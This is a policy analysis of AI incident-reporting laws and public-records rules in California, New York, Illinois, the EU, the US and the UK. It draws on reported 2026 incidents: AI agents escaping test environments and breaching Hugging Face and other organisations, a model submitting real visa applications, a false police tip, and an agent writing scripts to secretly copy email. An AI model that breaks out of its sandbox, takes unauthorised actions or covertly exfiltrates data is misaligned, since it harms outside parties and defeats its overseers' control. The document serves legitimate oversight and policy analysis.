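| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems, then concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| Probably by 30 July | OpenAI acknowledges its part | The public |
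| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation | The public |

The date of OpenAI's acknowledgement is inferred. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, and Hardwareluxx thinks the Hugging Face breach prompted the search.

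Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A stricter reporting deadline for developers would not have changed that, because the time limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

Governments contributed little to what the public learned in July and August. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026, the think tank GovAI similarly says that the public heard about the year's incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions had reporting laws by then.

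### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
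- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach caused no known death or injury, so it doesn't fit SB 53's categories for stolen weights and loss of control, which require one or the other. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but only above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public about the breach suggests harm on that scale.

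The deception category is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. The agents got past OpenAI's controls. Someone arguing for a report could say that a model's ability to escape and attack another company for two days shows that the catastrophic risk is higher than its developer believed. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer. It could also say that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, although this test was not meant to elicit an attack on a real company.

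State officials evidently did not accept the broader reading, and Pho (2026) reported their position on 9 September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the high bar to the law covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. That summary omits deception, the only category that a breach without casualties could plausibly fall under.

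In most cases the state never gets to make this judgement. The developer classifies the event first, and if it decides that the definition doesn't apply, it doesn't have to tell anyone that it considered the question. Officials could assess the Hugging Face breach because it was already in the news. SB 53's civil penalties also cover a large developer's failure to report, but the attorney general can sue only after learning of the incident.

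New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. They conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. If the same thing happened in 2027, with all three laws in force, the developer would probably still not have to report it to any of the three states.

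### Deadlines, and the time before they start

The laws differ more in how quickly they require a report than in which incidents they cover. The last column below shows when OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due if every law had been in force and had covered the breach, and if the reporting period had started on 20 July.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Hypothetical due date |
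|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |

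California's deadline is the longest of the four. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's law, would have allowed only 72 hours.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury, so the 24-hour rule would not clearly apply if a developer lost control of a model that was about to hurt someone for the first time.

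The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

None of these deadlines limits how long a developer can take to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. In another case, a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to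 the government, and it disclosed the incident publicly in October.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

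A 72-hour deadline that covered such events would have eliminated most of the delay in the Australian case. It would have shortened the Philadelphia delay very little, because most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Catching that sort of incident sooner requires a duty to monitor models, which SB 53 does not explicitly impose.

### What California does with a report

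Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. SB 53 requires a developer's report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it has changed since. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it isn't required to.

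The Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer files. The office or the attorney general can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests.

That leaves the public with an annual summary. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not require the office to publish the report, although reports to a legislature usually become public.

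The first edition may contain almost nothing, because the office could truthfully record no incidents for 2026 unless developers have filed reports that outsiders don't know about. Yet the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The office also has a reason to keep its accounts of incidents vague, because so few companies train frontier models that the details could identify an unnamed developer.

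Large frontier developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and the public sees even less of these. SB 53 doesn't specify how developers should assess the risks or how long a summary should be.

The summaries are exempt from records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The annual report doesn't have to cover them. The clause that lets officials pass documents to the Legislature and the Governor lists incident reports and reports from employees, but not these summaries. Legislators may therefore have to ask AI companies whether they are worried about their own unreleased models.

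The Hugging Face breach began during this kind of internal use. If it led OpenAI to revise its assessment of catastrophic risk, a later summary should include the revision, but only a few state employees could read it.

### Why OpenAI notified the European Union

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

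- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta say it arguably falls outside the definition, since it caused none of these harms. They cite Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but he treats the incident as reportable and doubts only whether future ones will be. Under European Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that has signed the Code has good reason to follow it.

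*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the Act more broadly. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

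On this view, a developer has to tell the AI Office about a model's attempt to break out of its test environment only if the attempt succeeds, even though the developer learns nearly as much about the model from a failed attempt.

OpenAI's notice to Brussels doesn't contradict California's decision, because the two laws set different thresholds and a company may choose to notify a regulator when it isn't sure it has to.

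The AI Office found the information that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews. The Office had gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August. Those requests covered similar subjects, including safety, security and outside evaluations, but the Commission has not publicly identified the recipients. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had so far found no violation and imposed no sanction.

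The EU process let officials ask follow-up questions, which California's process did not do in this case. But neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to show incident reports to the public.

### What federal law requires in the United States

Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It fits poorly when an agent breaks in without being told to, and it doesn't create a reporting duty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September, commits them to internal controls and audits, but it is voluntary.

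The federal government has nevertheless started to ask for reports. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though this requirement does not appear to rest on any statute. Hoefer recounts that at its first formal meeting the force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

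The following day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes a significant action nobody told it to take and thereby undermines the limits or safeguards its operator put in place. The incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company. The guidance excludes cases caused primarily by an adversary's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page that the agent reads.

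Under this definition, the Hugging Face breach looks like a control incident for OpenAI, and it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The visa applications look like a control incident too, although no one hacked anything. The guidance recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Following it is voluntary, but companies that do will produce far better reports than SB 53 requires.

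State law could make voluntary federal guidance binding on some developers. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules, as long as its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal alternative breaks state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. But that standard need not require any report to California.

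### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that existing laws neither bring incidents to light reliably nor help other developers learn from them. It recommends that policymakers should:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
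4. require more reliable agent attribution, so that investigators can tell whose agent did what
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons

Near misses are the biggest change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have resulted in real-world harm but did not. OpenAI disclosed an example on 18 November 2026. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI suspects that part of the model's training caused this but isn't sure. Other developers who use similar training would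 want to know about it before one of their own agents runs such a script.

The recommendation on training and testing would probably change less in California than it seems to. SB 53 already covers internal use and excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. The main obstacle to reporting there is the requirement that an incident involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. The recommendation could matter more in the EU, because it would settle the argument about models that haven't reached the market.

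Attribution and preserved data would have helped in July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. Better attribution could shorten that delay, and an investigator who arrives weeks later can only use the logs the developer has kept.

#### Too many reports

Near misses are much harder to count than to define, because developers run hacking tests many thousands of times and a model that probes the edge of its test environment arguably creates a near miss on every attempt. If the law penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily, a cautious company will report everything. Under SB 53's current rule, the Office of Emergency Services would have to review every report and could overlook the serious cases.

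Anthropic's search found three breaches in more than 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, so a rule limited to actual intrusions would not produce too many reports to handle. There must have been many more near misses, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many.

One answer is for developers to report actual intrusions within days and near misses in quarterly batches, grouped by type of failure. California already receives internal-use summaries every three months, so the batches wouldn't need a new timetable. Another answer is to require reports only above a threshold and invite voluntary ones below it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

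#### Less candid reports

Hoefer explains that a useful incident report contains the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor needs: what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. This is a practical worry for OpenAI, which California's attorney general sued in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit will advise engineers to write as little as the law allows.

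Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting altogether. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

Safe harbours are the usual remedy, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed them for AI before the recent incidents. They weaken accountability, since a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it promptly. A narrow version seems more defensible. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them sue over the incident with other evidence. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows much about how AI companies would respond.

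Even without a safe harbour, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about their failures. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on 16 September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that OpenAI had revealed six more cases and was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. But the public was already alarmed when these disclosures came, and companies may be less open once attention fades. Google was less open even then. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Fischer and Presta say Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

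#### Security, and incidents that developers can't see

An attacker could learn from a collection of detailed incident reports which safeguards fail and how. SB 53's closing findings cite this risk as a reason for secrecy, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a strong objection to publishing technical details before a flaw is fixed, but a much weaker one to publishing an incident's date, the developer's name and the general type of failure, which is roughly what the public now knows about the Hugging Face incident.

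Sharing lessons within the industry is a middle course. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used.

Matias and Zhang raise a problem that GovAI's list doesn't solve. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, other people run the model on their own machines, and the developer may never hear about an incident. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They want everyone in the supply chain to report incidents, including the companies that deploy agents. This would catch more incidents but also place duties on many businesses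 that have no safety staff.

### California reconsiders its law

After the breach, OpenAI used a LinkedIn post to ask California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the post a surprising reversal for a company that had opposed California's AI safety legislation in 2024.

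OpenAI's wording describes something very close to the Hugging Face breach and would address late detection. It is narrower than GovAI's proposal and would leave out the visa applications, for instance, because the model that filed them didn't need to get past anyone's security. In the quoted passage, OpenAI also asks for monitoring, which a company can do without telling the state what it finds.

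On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes by 16 November. He asked them how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. He also asked about outside evaluators and a way to shut models down in an emergency. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, which Newsom had suggested that week.

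Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists those that bear on incident reports:

- Developers should report more kinds of safety incident to government agencies.
- The deadline for critical safety incidents should fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
- Whistleblower protections should extend to contractors and former employees.

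The new deadline would be shorter than New York's or Illinois's, but the wider definition matters more, because OpenAI would still not have had to report the Hugging Face breach if only the deadline had changed. Protecting former employees could also help, since sometimes only people inside a company know that it has misclassified an incident.

Sending more reports to agencies would not by itself give the public more information. Under SB 53's present rules, the additional reports would be confidential, and the public would see them only as numbers in the annual summary. A legislature could change this by requiring the office to publish a short notice of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the flaw.

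The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators on a law that would introduce "full incident reporting" and a power to shut models down. CalMatters reported no special session, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. At the end of November 2026, the 15-day deadline and the narrow definition were still the law.

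## The public right to request government records, and its exemptions

Freedom of information laws cover a private developer's files only when a public body holds a copy. Under these laws, anyone may request documents about an OpenAI model from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, but not from OpenAI.

A records request covers only documents the government has created or obtained, not those it merely has the power to obtain. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The agency was entitled to collect the data from the private researchers but had never done so, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. So if officials read a document on a developer's premises and don't keep a copy, a later request can cover only the officials' own notes.

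Access also depends on which public body has the record. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers executive departments, independent regulators and the Executive Office of the President, but not Congress or the courts (GovInfo, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*). Judges have also excluded White House groups that only advise the president, including a task force on regulation in *Meyer v. Bush* (1993). If the White House's Super Intelligence Force has the same status, people can use FOIA to get the incident reports it receives only if an agency covered by the Act also has them.

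### A request's path through a federal agency

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed four FOIA requests about the federal framework for reviewing frontier models before release (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It didn't have to give a reason, because FOIA requires only a reasonable description of the records, though naming an office, a company and a range of dates makes the search easier. The group also asked for any questionnaires that staff had completed about their searches. The questionnaires could show whether an office that found no records had looked in the right place.

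The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a request. It can take up to 10 more if, for example, it has to consult another agency or collect a large volume of records. If the agency decides to comply, FOIA requires only that it release the records "promptly", so the requester may still have to wait for them.

Some requests take much longer. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, for reports that companies had filed under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He submitted the request on 23 July 2024 and an answer was due on 20 August, but in March 2025 the request still had no estimated completion date. Another part of the Commerce Department had handled that reporting, so NIST may not have held many of the reports.

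A requester can ask for expedited processing, which puts the request ahead of others, and the agency must decide within 10 days whether to grant it. People whose main work is informing the public qualify if they show an urgent need to report on government activity. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) is dated 1 September, before the ordinary 20-working-day deadline had passed, so the lawsuit is probably about expedited processing.

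Agencies charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying, but charge journalists and academic researchers only for copying. An agency must waive or reduce the fee if release would significantly improve public understanding of how the government operates and the requester's interest isn't mainly commercial. A request about how CAISI handled a dangerous test result fits the first condition better than a request about the model alone.

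If the records contain a company's information, the agency usually asks the company for its views. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to use this step to find out whether the company keeps the information private and expected the government to do the same. The company cannot veto a release, but it can sue to stop one. The requester normally takes no part in this exchange, which lengthens the wait.

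An agency that withholds exempt material must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from it. The agency must mark how much it removed and cite the exemption, unless the marking would itself cause harm. Since 2016, it may withhold exempt material only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or can show that another law prohibits disclosure.

After a refusal, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to decide. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof and the judge can read the disputed records in private. If the agency misses its deadline for answering the original request, the requester can go straight to court. Requesters who substantially prevail can recover legal costs, but they have to pay for the case until then.

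An agency must post a released record online if people have requested it three times or seem likely to keep requesting it.

### How the other laws differ

| Law | Who can ask | First decision due | Route after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | Anyone | 20 working days, plus up to 10 | Agency head, then federal court |
| California Public Records Act | Anyone | 10 days, plus up to 14 | State court |
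| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | EU citizens, residents and registered organisations | 15 working days, plus up to 15 | The same institution again, then the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Anyone | 20 working days, or longer to weigh the public interest | Internal review, the information regulator, then a tribunal |

California's deadline is the shortest, but it applies only to deciding whether the agency has records it must disclose. The agency then estimates when it will hand them over. In the UK, a central government department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, calculated as 24 hours of staff time. A request as broad as "all correspondence with Google about AI" therefore risks refusal.

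Six of FOIA's nine exemptions are likely to matter for frontier AI:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects. A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 counts only if it specifically cites this exemption.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government.
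- Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations and legal advice.
- Exemption 6 protects personal privacy.
- Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records if release would cause a listed harm, such as exposing investigative techniques.

The Internal Revenue Service used Exemption 7 to withhold much of the "data cards" describing its AI models. A federal judge ruled partly for the agency and partly against it on 14 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

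The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data about explosives stored at a base. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is not a law enforcement agency, so to withhold any instructions it held for bypassing a model's safeguards, it would probably have to classify them, rely on another statute or treat them as a company's confidential information.

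California law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, police investigation files and some drafts. A catch-all exemption also lets an agency withhold other records if it proves that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

In the UK, requests about the AI Security Institute go to its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department can withhold information whose release would harm commercial interests, national security or frank internal advice, but only if the public interest favours secrecy. It can withhold information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without weighing the public interest. This exemption could cover a lot of the institute's cybersecurity work, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ.

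### What counts as confidential after *Argus Leader*

For 45 years, federal courts decided whether business information was confidential largely by asking whether its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. A 1992 ruling limited this test to information that companies had to provide.

The Supreme Court discarded the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the payment figures. A trial judge found the predicted harm to retailers speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade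 group took over the case and won.

The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice tells agencies to consider both conditions and accepts that an assurance can be implicit, for instance if an agency has long protected similar records.

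Frontier developers can probably meet these conditions easily for unpublished test results, especially if they submit the results under an agreement that promises confidentiality. But a developer can hardly claim that a result it published in a system card is private. According to the Department of Justice, information also loses its confidential character when developers submit it if the government has told them that it intends to publish it.

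Requesters can still argue about harm because of the 2016 amendment. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that an agency using Exemption 4 must foresee that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. The ruling restores something close to the old competitive-harm test, at least in that court's territory.

Trade secrets have separate protection, but the appeals court in Washington, DC, defines them narrowly, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. A training method might qualify, but a score on a bioweapons test looks more like ordinary confidential information.

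Exemption 4 fits poorly when CAISI produces the results itself, since it didn't obtain them from the company. A federal technology transfer statute may protect those results if they come from a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share research. According to Midpage's *Hitkansut LLC* (2013), the statute bars release of the partner's protected information and lets the government withhold its own information for up to five years.

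A court applied the five-year rule in *DeLorme Publishing Co. v. National Oceanic & Atmospheric Administration*, where a federal agency withheld electronic chart data it had compiled. If the rule covered CAISI's tests of a 2026 model, the public might have to wait until 2031 for the results. CAISI uses the cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) to which the rule applies, as NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* shows, but its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding. Whether the rule protected test results would depend on the legal form of the agreement and on what the information revealed.

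### The EU's public-interest override

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001 applies to its documents. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, inspection or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such override. The EU override doesn't apply to the public security exception, so a convincing argument that a document would help attackers would probably be enough for the Commission to withhold it.

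The override is hard to win. EU courts expect the requester to give specific reasons for needing the document, and a general appeal to transparency seldom works. In *Breyer v REA*, a member of the European Parliament sought documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of automated lie detection for travellers. The General Court annulled part of the refusal in 2021, but it didn't accept that public concern about the technology overrode the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

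Article 78 of the AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality, which requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests when they handle information obtained under the Act. The duty covers what developers of general-purpose models submit, including model reports and incident reports.

Article 78 requires authorities to respect confidentiality in accordance with EU or national law, but it doesn't say that the right of access stops applying. The Commission is therefore likely to cite it to support the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001. It could also ask the courts to presume that the AI Office's files are confidential as a category, as they already do for merger and state-aid files. The Commission would then not have to justify each refusal document by document, and the requester would have to rebut the presumption.

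### How state frontier AI laws narrow the right

California's *SB 53* exempts three kinds of records from the Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports by covered employees. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The New York and Illinois statutes contain similar but not identical exemptions.

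| Record | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Covered employees' reports | Exempt | Not listed | Exempt, but with a faulty cross-reference |
| Unredacted audits and auditors' papers | Not listed | Not listed | Exempt |

New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has no exemption specifically for employees' reports. An employee's report of a critical safety incident through the state's reporting mechanism would probably still be exempt from disclosure. But a letter alleging that a company ignores its own framework would have to fit an ordinary exemption, such as the one for personal privacy, to be withheld.

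The Illinois General Assembly exempted employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but Section 30 concerns the Act's relation to other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably treat the reference as a drafting error, because otherwise the exemption would cover nothing, but a requester could contest that reading.

Illinois's exemption for unredacted audits may also matter less than it seems, because the state may never hold one. Developers have to send the state only a redacted report, and they can make auditors work on their premises without copying anything. An earlier text of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, with a summary going to the attorney general. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that one version exempted even the summary from records requests.

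California's incident exemption covers reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not clearly cover the urgent warnings that developers may send to the police or another authority instead. The New York and Illinois exemptions have the same gap. Police could probably withhold these warnings under their exemption for investigations, but a public health department might have to show why secrecy serves the public.

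State exemptions don't bind federal agencies. If California forwards an incident report to a federal agency, FOIA applies to the agency's copy. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only information that a federal statute protects from disclosure, so the agency would need another ground to withhold the report, probably Exemption 4.

### Three hypothetical requests

#### An incident report

If a reporter asked California's Office of Emergency Services for a report that a model had deceived its developer's staff and evaded monitoring, the office would cite SB 53 and could withhold the whole report. The reporter couldn't argue that the public interest outweighs the exemption, because the legislature has already decided the question for this category of record.

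The reporter might do better to ask for records about how the office handles such reports. SB 53 doesn't expressly exempt the written review procedure, a log of when reports arrived, or a letter forwarding a report to another agency. The office could still argue that a date would identify the developer, but it would have to justify withholding the date under the catch-all exemption.

A federal agency holding a developer's account of an incident would probably invoke Exemption 4 for the account and Exemption 5 for officials' analysis of it. It would still have to release any separable facts that the developer had already made public. The European Commission would probably cite commercial interests, its investigation and Article 78 to withhold OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face breach. It might release a list of documents and a redacted covering letter. A request made after the investigation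 closed would be more likely to succeed.

#### A government testing agreement

CAISI's testing agreements are a more promising target. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI announced agreements with three more companies in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

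A requester should ask for both versions of the 2024 agreements, because comparing them would show what the government gave up or gained. CAISI would probably use Exemption 4 to withhold details of how its staff reach unreleased models, and Exemption 1 to withhold any classified test plan. If an agreement was set up as cooperative research, CAISI could also cite Exemption 3. It would have more trouble withholding the purpose, the duration and the rules on publishing results, because the government helped write them and these terms reveal little about a company's business. A clause letting a developer edit or block CAISI's findings would be more useful to outsiders than most of the technical annexes.

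In the UK, a tribunal held in *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006) that a concluded contract is not normally information obtained from the other party. That would make it hard to withhold a whole agreement with the AI Security Institute as information given in confidence. The institute's department could still withhold particular terms to protect commercial interests, if the public interest favoured secrecy.

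#### Officials' emails with a developer

Suppose a researcher asks the Commerce Department for its emails with a developer's lobbyists about a proposed testing rule. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to outsiders who write to an agency in their own interest. The department could still withhold officials' internal comments on the emails, business plans in the attachments under Exemption 4, and private phone numbers under Exemption 6. The researcher would probably get the dates, most of the names and the lobbyists' arguments.

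In California, correspondence with the governor's office is exempt from disclosure, but a letter sent there may still be available if the developer also sent it to the Office of Emergency Services. Officials can't avoid a request by using a private account, because the California Supreme Court held in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017) that messages about public business can be public records wherever officials keep them.

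An equivalent request in the EU can produce messages only if officials kept them, even if the requester wins in court. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not credibly explained why it couldn't find them.

### Are the exemptions justified?

Governments have long argued that they get better information when they keep it confidential. According to *Exemption 4*, a chapter in an older edition of the Justice Department's FOIA guide, the exemption encourages companies to volunteer useful information and makes the information they must submit more reliable.

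The nuclear industry offers a close parallel. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up an institute to study safety incidents at their plants. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission kept them private. A campaign group requested the reports, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) the appeals court sided with the commission, partly because disclosure could discourage organizations from volunteering information.

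This reasoning is weaker for incident reports under SB 53, because large developers risk a penalty if they don't file them. But the law doesn't require a developer to explain the cause of an incident or admit that its engineers ignored a warning, and the prospect of a records request could well deter it from volunteering such details. No one has yet measured how much more candid the exemption makes AI companies.

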